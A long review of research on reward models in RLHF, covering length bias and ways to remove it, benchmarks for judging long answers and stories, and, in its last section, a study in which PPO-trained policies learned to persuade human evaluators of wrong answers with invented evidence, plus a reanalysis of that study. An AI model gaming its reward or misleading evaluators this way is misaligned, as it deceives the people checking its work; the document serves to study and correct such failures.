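A win rate measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. By this measure, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons did no better than a formula that counts tokens.

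Length alone doesn't explain the simulated annotators' choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, because the starting model rarely repeats itself, and so leads the policy to add description instead. Win rates on WebGPT and RLCD were lower without the penalty, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

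### Where the bias comes from

The preference data favour longer answers only slightly. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. WebGPT's labels favour longer answers the least, but it has the strongest correlation between reward and length, so reward-model training must amplify the length bias in the labels.

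Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data and tracked how far the preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected answer's in each pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which means that the reward model learned little from them. People had usually preferred the longer answer in pairs with large positive gaps, and the shorter answer in pairs where the reward model was confidently wrong. They conclude that a small number of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, may dominate training. A 13B reward model was only slightly more accurate than the 7B one, so a lack of capacity doesn't seem to be the main cause.

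Two further experiments suggest that PPO itself doesn't cause the longer answers. When a reward model was trained on harmlessness judgements, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and PPO with that model did not lengthen the answers. DPO, which doesn't use PPO, lengthened answers on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT.

### What the interventions achieved

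Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO:

- Tripling the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. Larger values stopped the policy from learning.
- Rescaling the reward by its recent mean and standard deviation.
- Adding a penalty proportional to length.
- Replacing answers above a length threshold with other answers from the batch, so that no update encouraged the long ones.

They also tried three changes to the reward model's training data. Balancing removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. Augmentation added pairs in which an answer to the question asked was preferred over an answer to a different question. Truncation kept roughly the half of the data on which an earlier reward model was least confident.

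The table below gives mean tokens and the win rate against standard PPO. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no PPO | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward rescaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
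| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Replacing long answers | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Balancing | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Augmentation | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Truncation | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

None of the changes to PPO improved on standard PPO, and all of them produced longer answers than the starting model. But on WebGPT, rescaling the reward removed most of the extra length and barely lowered the win rate.

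Balancing had very different effects on the three datasets. On WebGPT it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, so it had learned almost nothing else. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer predicted the labels. On Stack, the correlation dropped to −0.09 and accuracy remained at 61.9%. The Stack policy then wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and the annotators preferred them to standard PPO's 257-token answers 57% of the time. This result is more convincing because the annotators may favour longer answers.

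Augmentation reduced the correlation between reward and length on every dataset, to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, without lowering accuracy. On RLCD, however, the policy's answers were longer than under standard PPO, so PPO can evidently still exploit a weaker correlation.

### Two reward heads

Balancing discards comparisons, some of which contain useful information about quality. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, keep all the comparisons and train the reward model to separate length from the rest of its score. Their reward model has two output heads, each a linear function of the same internal features h:

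r_qual = w_qual · h and r_len = w_len · h

Training minimises a sum of three kinds of loss. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the total of the two heads, r_qual + r_len. The length loss uses the Pearson correlation ρ across a training batch:

| ρ(r_qual, length) | − ρ(r_len, length)

The correlation loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head's output is uncorrelated with length and the length head's output is perfectly correlated with it. Because the ranking loss uses the sum of the two heads' outputs, the length head can account for the bias toward long answers in the preference labels, and the quality head can learn from the other differences between the two responses.

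The third loss, |w_qual · w_len|, pushes the two heads to use different directions in the feature space. Setting all the quality head's weights to zero would minimise both extra losses, so Chen and colleagues prevent this with weight normalisation. After training they discard the length head, and PPO uses only r_qual.

The reward models started from the 7B chat model Vicuna and were trained on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked.

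| | Ordinary reward model | Two heads, no orthogonality loss | Full ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length | 0.451 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when the longer answer won | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when the shorter answer won | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so overall accuracy makes a reward model that overrates length look better than it is. Other reward benchmarks can have the same problem. ODIN removed nearly all the correlation between reward and length while losing less than 1 point of accuracy. Yet in more than half of the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, it still scored the longer one higher.

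The way Chen and colleagues compute the correlation may explain this. They calculate it separately for preferred and rejected responses, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts. The quality head's scores can therefore have almost no correlation with length across the batch and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same question. PPO and GRPO both exploit score differences between answers to the same prompt, so this tendency can still push the policy towards longer answers.

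Chen and colleagues compared the resulting policies at equal length. They trained many policies with different settings, had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with Vicuna's on 300 open-ended prompts, and plotted the scores against average length. They then took each method's best score at each length. At 210 tokens and above, ODIN did better than the ordinary reward model with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm with no value model. This was true even though they searched more settings for the ordinary reward model, including length penalties and limits on the size of the reward.

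Eight students compared ODIN policies with policies trained using a length penalty, at matched lengths between 230 and 260 tokens, and favoured ODIN in every comparison. Each comparison used only 60 prompts. The range of lengths was also narrow, so the result may not hold for answers of a thousand words.

### When a longer answer is better

Comparing answers of equal length leaves out any benefit of a longer answer. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) studied that benefit by building rewards from simple, measurable features. Their first reward was the number of words divided by 100. They then multiplied it by the fraction of three-word sequences that were unique, which penalises repetition, and by a relevance score, which measures how closely the answer matches the question in a text-retrieval model's representation.

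Their final reward, RER, uses this product only for open-ended questions. For closed questions, such as how many films are in a series, RER replaces the length reward with a reward for similarity to a reference answer but keeps the repetition penalty. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types.

Kim and Seo trained policies for up to 5,000 PPO steps using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Every 500 steps, they scored the policies with StarlingRM, a 34B reward model that served as the simulated rater. The first column of figures below shows the rank correlation between the hand-built reward and StarlingRM's score during training, and the others show mean tokens and the win rate on AlpacaEval.

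| Reward | Correlation with StarlingRM | Tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 126 | 15.9% |
| Length | −0.66 | 351 | 16.9% |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 285 | 20.3% |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 305 | 23.2% |
| RER | 0.99 | 243 | 23.4% |
| StarlingRM itself | – | 220 | 29.1% |

With the length reward alone, StarlingRM's score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily. Kim and Seo think this explains why Singhal and colleagues found a length reward so effective, since Singhal and colleagues' runs usually lasted 150 to 200 steps and never more than 400. But Singhal and colleagues' reward fell once an answer passed its target length, whereas Kim and Seo's kept rising as answers grew longer.

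Rewarding relevance alone didn't raise StarlingRM's score either, so length contributed something that relevance could not, as long as the extra words stayed on topic and didn't repeat earlier ones. On closed questions, the policy's StarlingRM score was higher when RER didn't reward length. In a second set of experiments, rewarding length on every question, even with the repetition and relevance terms, lowered the score on standard language tasks from 34.9 to 22.6, while RER kept it at 34.9. That score measures overlap with a reference answer, so superfluous words could account for some of the drop.

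StarlingRM may overrate length, so these experiments can't show how long people want answers to be. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents another method for removing the bias, notes that people often prefer detailed explanations and sometimes ask for them. If so, reward should correlate positively with length for some questions, and a method that forces the correlation to zero discards information about quality.

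Some evidence that a reward model has been debiased for length is hard to interpret. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal regularisation term to reward-model training and finds that, with stronger regularisation, the reward model ranks shorter responses higher among 50 answers to a prompt. The ranking alone doesn't show whether those shorter answers were better. A more informative test changes an answer's length while keeping its correctness the same.

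### Do current reward models still favour length?

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran such a test on four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. For each problem in a set of school mathematics questions, they collected a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without padding.

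All five reward models showed a statistically significant length bias, but not in the same direction. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, yet it usually scored a padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several of the newer models favored shorter answers and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

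A simple correlation between reward and length would not have shown that some newer reward models penalised padding. One of them, an 8B Skywork model, still had a rank correlation of 0.27 between reward and length on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The longer responses in that benchmark may be better, or may answer questions that need more words.

When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 across the five reward models. The 2023 reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The studies used different prompts and policies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a strong, general preference for length is no longer typical.

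To reduce the remaining length bias, Fein and colleagues found the average difference between a reward model's internal representations of padded and concise answers, and subtracted that component before computing the score. On the same test, this reduced the average correlation to 0.04, and best-of-n selection then did better on length-adjusted AlpacaEval with four of the five reward models. They didn't train a policy with the corrected rewards. They also note that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where answers are harder to check than in arithmetic.

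Penalising length during training can cause a different problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3B Llama model with the same Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that it answered in its own words. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With no penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. The pattern held across four runs at each setting.

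Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty redirected the policy towards confidence, another feature that the reward model overrates. Phrases that express doubt also take up tokens, so the penalty could have removed some of them directly. In either case, the training would have looked successful if only answer length had been checked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed dataset can always distinguish removing a bias from moving it to another feature. They recommend measuring length, confidence and excessive agreement with the user on the trained policy's own answers, alongside correctness.

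## How well general reward models judge long text

The tests of length bias used answers of a few hundred words, and the early benchmarks for reward models used short answers too. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely adopted benchmark, gives a reward model one preferred and one rejected response to each prompt and counts how often it scores the preferred one higher. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-form RewardBench* that responses in such benchmarks usually run to tens or hundreds of tokens, while those in their own average about 3,000. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a similar test from stories that average about 3,000 words.

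### One preferred response against three

Long-form RewardBench covers open questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing (such as articles, stories and reports) and mathematical reasoning. Outside the reasoning part, each item has one preferred response and three rejected ones. A reward model gets the item right only if it puts the preferred response above all three, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A reward model that ordered any two responses correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 73% of these items right. The reasoning problems use pairs, where guessing succeeds 50% of the time, because Huang and colleagues had trouble finding three wrong solutions for every correct one. Across the whole benchmark, guessing succeeds about 32% of the time.

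The paper gives the total as 1,816 items, but its counts for the five parts (227, 239, 332, 328 and 458) add up to 1,584. The average response lengths and most of the overall scores also fit 1,584, so the printed total is probably wrong.

Language models supplied the labels for every part except reasoning, where an automatic check of the solution decided the label. For the other parts, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the responses against them. Huang and colleagues picked one response at random and three that had scored lower, and kept the item only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred the higher-scoring response in all three comparisons. A reward model's high score on these parts therefore means agreement with GPT-4o and Gemini, whose preferences may differ from what human readers want.

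The preferred responses are also longer, by 33% to 55% on average outside the reasoning part. Most of them come from large proprietary models, while the rejected ones come mainly from smaller models. Huang and colleagues argue that longer responses often contain more useful information, which is plausible for these tasks. But a reward model could also score well by favouring length or the style of stronger models. The results include no score for a rule that always picks the longest response, so it is unclear how well such shortcuts would score.

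Huang and colleagues report results for 22 reward models. Some are classifiers, which output a number, like the reward models described so far. The others are generative judges, which are language models that write their verdict as text. The table shows the accuracy of a selection of these models, in per cent.

| Reward model | Overall | Open questions | Retrieval | Chat | Writing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
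| Skywork V2 3B (classifier) | 74.9 | 87.5 | 57.3 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 74.6 | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (classifier) | 74.4 | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 73.6 | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 60.9 | 46.5 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.9 | 73.1 |

With about 1,600 items, an overall score has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the leading models are effectively tied. The top row also looks unreliable. Its five scores imply an average of about 75.5, and the only two models above 62% on open questions are Skywork V2 classifiers, which score unusually low on retrieval. The paper may have swapped the open-question and retrieval scores for these two models.

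Most classifiers score about 70% on the reasoning pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 90%. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the judges' ability to work through a solution before giving a verdict.

### Choosing a response and scoring it alone

Classifiers score each response by itself, as PPO requires, but for the results in the table, the judges compared all the responses to a prompt and picked the best. When Huang and colleagues had the same judges score each response separately, the judges' accuracy fell sharply.

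| Judge | Choosing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 41.1% |

Without the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o gets about 56% by choosing and 32% by scoring, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 4 may be an exception. The paper lists the model's overall scoring result as 58.9%, but its results for the five parts imply about 73%, close to the 74.4% it gets by choosing.

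Much of the drop comes from ties. Judges often gave the same score to several responses, and Huang and colleagues counted an item as wrong if any rejected response tied with the preferred one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to the first benchmark, found the same lack of fine distinctions but gave half a point for a two-way tie and a third for a three-way tie. This rule is closer to what happens in training, because GRPO gives tied responses the same advantage, so a tie wastes a comparison but doesn't push the policy towards the worse response. The scoring results therefore exaggerate how often these judges would push a policy towards worse responses, though the policy would also learn little from a reward with so many ties.

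GPT-4o's 56% is also odd because GPT-4o produced the scores behind the labels. It wrote criteria for each prompt, then scored responses against them one by one. How GPT-4o rates a long text evidently depends a good deal on how it is asked to judge.

Language models fine-tuned as judges did worse still, often because they failed to answer in the required format. RISE, a 32B judge, gave invalid answers on 47% of items when scoring and 23% when choosing. Huang and colleagues think these models have overfitted to comparing two responses at a time.

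### Planted errors

Huang and colleagues tested whether reward models detect flaws deep inside long responses, which a benchmark score doesn't show. They took 100 prompts from outside the reasoning part and had Gemini 2.5 write responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made two copies of each response, then inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one and a similar but true or harmless statement at the same position in the other. The copies were otherwise identical, so the reward model had only to score the one without the flaw higher.

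The number of positions tested rose with length, from one in a 1,000-token response to eight in an 8,000-token response. Across all lengths, that makes 36 positions per prompt, so 100 prompts and two kinds of error give the test's 7,200 pairs.

An 8B Skywork classifier handled long responses well but was best at catching errors near the end. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as responses grew, and it missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. Language models show a similar weakness when they search long documents for information. Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier learns to attend to the later part of a text because the two texts in a training pair start with the same prompt and differ only later. They did not test this explanation.

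If other classifiers behave the same way, a false claim in an essay's opening would reduce the policy's reward less than the same claim in the conclusion. But Huang and colleagues tested only one model of each kind, and a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. When building the factual part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with mistakes language models made on their own than with mistakes the language models had been told to make.

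Huang and colleagues also divided 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained reward models on each. Classifiers scored about the same on the benchmark regardless of the group they were trained on, while generative judges tended to do better after training on longer texts. A shortage of long training examples therefore doesn't seem to limit classifiers, at least when language models supply the labels.

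### Is long text the difficulty?

Huang and colleagues conclude that current reward models do significantly worse on long text than on text in general, but the evidence for this depends on which general benchmark is used for comparison. Their results include scores on all three benchmarks for 16 models.

| Benchmark | Mean score, 16 models | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.3% | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 70.5% | about 25% |
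| Long-form RewardBench | 69.2% | about 32% |

The 20-point drop from the first RewardBench is almost the same on RewardBench 2, which uses ordinary chat responses. RewardBench 2 also compares one preferred response with three others, and about 70% of its prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. Most of the apparent long-form gap could therefore come from the harder format and newer prompts.

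After adjusting for chance, the 16 models do slightly worse on Long-form RewardBench, where they cover about 55% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, than on RewardBench 2, where they cover 61%. The gap is much larger for one strong model, Skywork's V2 8B classifier, which scores 71.5% on Long-form RewardBench. Huang and colleagues list its RewardBench 2 score as 74.5%, but Malik and colleagues report 84.1%, the best in their table.

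These comparisons can't isolate the effect of length, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and labels. The planted-error test is cleaner because it compares short and long versions of the same responses, and the classifier performed about as well as length increased.

### Stories

Human preference plays a larger part in StoryRMB, the benchmark in *StoryAlign*. It has 1,133 items, each with a premise, one preferred story and three rejected ones. The paper's counts differ, but by the most detailed one, there are 509 items in which a person wrote the preferred story for an online forum and language models wrote the other three. Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was best, asked annotators to confirm this, and dropped 91 items on which the annotators were unsure.

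In the remaining items, language models wrote all four stories, and four other language models ranked them. If the rankings agreed on at least about 80% of pairs, human annotators checked the combined ranking. Otherwise, the annotators ranked the stories themselves.

| Reward model | Accuracy on StoryRMB |
|---|---|
| StoryReward (Qwen3 8B) | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| Grok 3 | 62.4% |
| StoryReward (Llama 3.1 8B) | 61.4% |
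| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 49.7% |
| Skywork 27B | 32.7% |
| Skywork 8B | 31.0% |
| InternLM2 20B | 21.3% |
| InternLM2 7B | 18.7% |
| QRM 8B | 14.9% |

The best existing model, GPT-4o, gets a third of the items wrong, and three general classifiers score clearly below the 25% expected from guessing. Random error can't explain a score of 14.9% on more than a thousand items, so those classifiers must systematically reward something that the benchmark counts against a story. Xia and colleagues found that existing models did much worse when a human wrote the preferred story. A reward model that never picked the human-written story and guessed on the other items would score about 14%.

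The two Skywork classifiers scored higher on the writing part of Long-form RewardBench (74% for the 8B model and 72% for the 27B) than on StoryRMB, while GPT-4o scored lower (57%, against 66% on StoryRMB). The two tests differ in the kind of writing and in who decides which response is better. Both use long text and compare one preferred response with three others, so neither length nor format explains the contrast. A developer who used the Long-form RewardBench results to choose a reward model for fiction would pick either Skywork classifier over GPT-4o.

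### How the story pairs were made

Xia and colleagues trained two reward models of their own, both called StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories (93,729 by their table). The pairs came from four sources:

- About 6,000 pairs of human stories from the Chinese site Douban, matched by genre or by the author's column. GPT-4o wrote a premise that fitted both stories, and the more widely read story counted as the better one.
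- About 30,000 pairs of a human story and a language model's rewrite. The instructions limited the changes, for example to the ending or the emotional tone, and the original counted as better.
- About 10,000 pairs of stories by language models, one of which had seen a human version of the story. The story written with that help counted as better.
- The rest, about half, contained two stories by language models. Either another model picked the better one, or the story from the larger model counted as better.

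Xia and colleagues first used the human stories themselves as the preferred examples, but the resulting reward model scored below 30% on StoryRMB. They believe it had learned to recognise superficial differences between human and machine prose instead of judging the stories. They replaced these examples with the pairs in which one model had seen the human version.

StoryReward may still rely partly on that shortcut, because each of the 30,000 rewritten pairs still compares a human text with a machine-written one. A statistical measure of extreme sentence lengths was 12% higher in the stories that the Qwen version picked than in the benchmark's preferred stories. Xia and colleagues suggest that the model may score stories higher for uneven sentence lengths. A policy trained with this model could then learn to vary its sentence lengths without improving its plots.

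Of the data sources, the rewritten pairs also contributed most to accuracy. When Xia and colleagues replaced them with pairs of stories from larger and smaller models, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.9%. Replacing the Douban pairs or the continuation pairs lowered it by only 1 to 2 points. The choice of base model mattered more than any single data source, since training on the same pairs gave 75.0% accuracy with Qwen and 61.4% with Llama.

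During training, a reward model scores only the policy's own output, so the ability to tell human stories from machine ones would help little. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that StoryReward doesn't lead on items where language models wrote every story, and suggest that picking the best of several similar machine stories remains hard. Their best-of-n test is more encouraging. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and human annotators ranked them. When StoryReward and another reward model each picked one of the 16, StoryReward's choice ranked lower than the other model's in fewer than 30% of cases.

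The StoryReward paper reports a best-of-16 test but no policy training. Best-of-16 moves the output only 1.8 nats from the starting model by the formula Gao and colleagues used, far less than the over-optimised summary policies of Stiennon and colleagues moved. The test shows that StoryReward can pick good stories from an ordinary sample, but PPO would also push the policy towards stories that StoryReward overrates.

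### What accuracy predicts about training

Malik and colleagues measured how well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its performance in selecting responses and in PPO training. They first had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. They then trained the same 8B policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine standard tasks.

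| Reward models used in PPO | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine decent models, matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak models, matched to the policy | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6, 66.7 | 58.5, 57.0 |
| Three built on a different base model | 69.4, 71.9, 72.9 | 56.4, 55.8, 54.5 |

Very low reward-model accuracy hurt the policy, but above about 50%, higher accuracy did not improve it. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6%. The three highest-scoring reward models gave some of the worst results because they started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy belonged to the Tulu 3 family. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

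They also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a policy that improved and then got worse would appear in the table at its peak. The results therefore leave out much of the over-optimisation that a developer without an outside measure of quality would face.

*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models with similar accuracy on three benchmarks, each used to train the same 8B policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes and likewise found that a higher RewardBench score did not always bring better chat results. With its 7B reward model, reward rose largely because responses got longer, whereas response length stayed much more stable with the 72B model.

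Human judgements of the trained policies are rarer. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to label training pairs for the same 8B Llama model. They trained one policy on each set of labels with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model, though the differences were within the margin of error. One of the four was trained on labels from a 340-billion-parameter reward model. All nine reward models were popular or scored high on RewardBench, yet within this group higher RewardBench scores tended to go with worse policies.

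Accuracy on a large set of human preferences predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the figure is optimistic because Frick and colleagues compared many measures and highlighted the best. Reward models' scores in their weakest categories were more informative than their average scores, and Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit any area in which a reward model is weak. They caution that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model than DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses.

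A benchmark seems to predict training results better when it resembles the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with GRPO against 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' cultural performance, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim for responses tailored to individual users, under both best-of-n and PPO. By analogy, StoryRMB should predict the results of training a story-writing model better than RewardBench 2 does, but *StoryAlign* includes no PPO runs that test this.

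Counting errors may be too crude a way to judge a reward model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few even help. It therefore weights each error by its likely effect on the policy. The weighted measures usually correlated better than plain accuracy with results after RLHF, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

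## A reward model that never saw the story

A benchmark item usually includes all the text a reward model needs to tell the better response from the worse one, but the model may be given less when it scores responses during policy training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a policy to answer questions about long stories and to argue for its answers. The arguments became more convincing while the answers became no more accurate. Other researchers later read the code and found that the reward models had scored those arguments without being given the stories.

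### The experiment

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. Wen and colleagues reduced each question's four options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The policy chose an option and wrote an argument for it, a paragraph or two long in the published examples. True quality is easy to measure here because the chosen option is either right or wrong.

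The policy began as the 7B Llama 2 model, which the researchers fine-tuned on 531 example answers with arguments. They then ran PPO on 8,525 questions, once with each of two reward models:

- The general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena.
- The task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers to QuALITY questions and the arguments for them. Khan and colleagues had collected these in earlier experiments on debate between language models.

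To see how the training affected human readers, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They judged the policy's answers to 250 questions from before and after PPO, without knowing which version had written them. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of an average passage at 250 words a minute. They rated their confidence that the answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

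| | General reward model | Task-specific reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Approval of wrong answers | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

Accuracy fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model and barely changed with the task-specific one. The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators who were unsure about a correct answer were counted as wrong, which inflates the error rate, so a rate above 50% does not necessarily mean they did worse than chance.

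The changes in approval, accuracy and error together show which mistakes became more common. Let F be the share of all answers that were wrong but approved, and M the share that were right but not approved. Approval minus accuracy equals F − M, and the error rate equals F + M. For the general reward model, then:

change in F − change in M = 9.4 + 1.8 = 11.2

change in F + change in M = 7.4

F therefore rose by 9.3 points and M fell by 1.9, so the whole increase in error came from evaluators accepting wrong answers. For the task-specific reward model, if accuracy stayed exactly flat, F rose by 10.8 points and M by 4.8, so evaluators also approved fewer correct answers.

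Error rates rose for 76% of evaluators with the general reward model and 71% with the task-specific one, so a few gullible readers don't account for the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training. Before PPO, the policy often invented evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense, and some of its arguments started out defending one option and finished defending the other. After PPO, its arguments kept to one option and supported it with better-chosen or better-invented quotations. In one case, about the funding of open-access journals, the trained policy supported a wrong answer with a string of economic figures, and the evaluator agreed, citing the statistics as the reason.

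Wen and colleagues also trained a policy with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than with the reward models. PPO could evidently improve answers when the reward tracked correctness.

### What each model could read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) had planned to build on this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report running the original code with the general reward model and getting the same training curves, in which the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But about 98% of the trained policy's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The starting checkpoint that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time, which they hadn't known.

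If A and B are correct equally often, a policy that always answers B is right half the time whatever the stories contain. Its accuracy of near 50% is therefore not evidence that it used the stories, even partly.

One explanation is in the code, which cut every story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, but that limit would have allowed about eight times as much text. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It can misjudge this, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full stories.

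These figures leave very little room for improvement. A policy that answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed the rest would score

13.6% + 86.4% × 0.5 = 56.8%

The original policy started at about 52%. It could have gained a little more by spotting which option was worded like a correct answer. The policy trained on correctness alone may have done this if it also worked from shortened stories.

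During PPO, each reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's response, but not the story. The task-specific model also didn't see the story while it was learning from the human judgements. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this, although it presents the pipeline as standard. An appendix table in the original paper does list the reward models' inputs, without the story, but the text doesn't discuss the omission.

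### Restoring the story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment using the general reward setting, with three main changes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts up to 128,000 tokens. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering, rather than justifying its answer afterwards.

Reward and accuracy rose together with all three changes. To test how much the stories mattered, the researchers ran an ablation that kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's text again and hid the story from the reward model.

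| Run | Policy's text | Reward model's text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 | First 482 tokens | No story | About 52% → 50% |
| Ablation, Llama 3.1 | Shortened story | No story | Stayed near 50% |
| Full stories, Llama 3.1 | Full story | Full story | 49% → 72% |

The bottom two rows differ only in access to the story, so the missing text made a large difference to accuracy. Early in training, the policy often ran out of tokens before it gave an answer, and training accuracy started at 36%, so some of the improvement came from learning the format. But learning the format can't by itself take a policy from chance to 72% on questions with two options.

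In the ablation, hiding the story from the reward model again did not bring back the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so missing text alone doesn't explain that pattern. The new base model, the new prompts or the retuned training settings, which included the KL penalty, must have contributed, but Chandna and colleagues didn't separate their effects. In their summary, they attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, which is more than their ablation supports.

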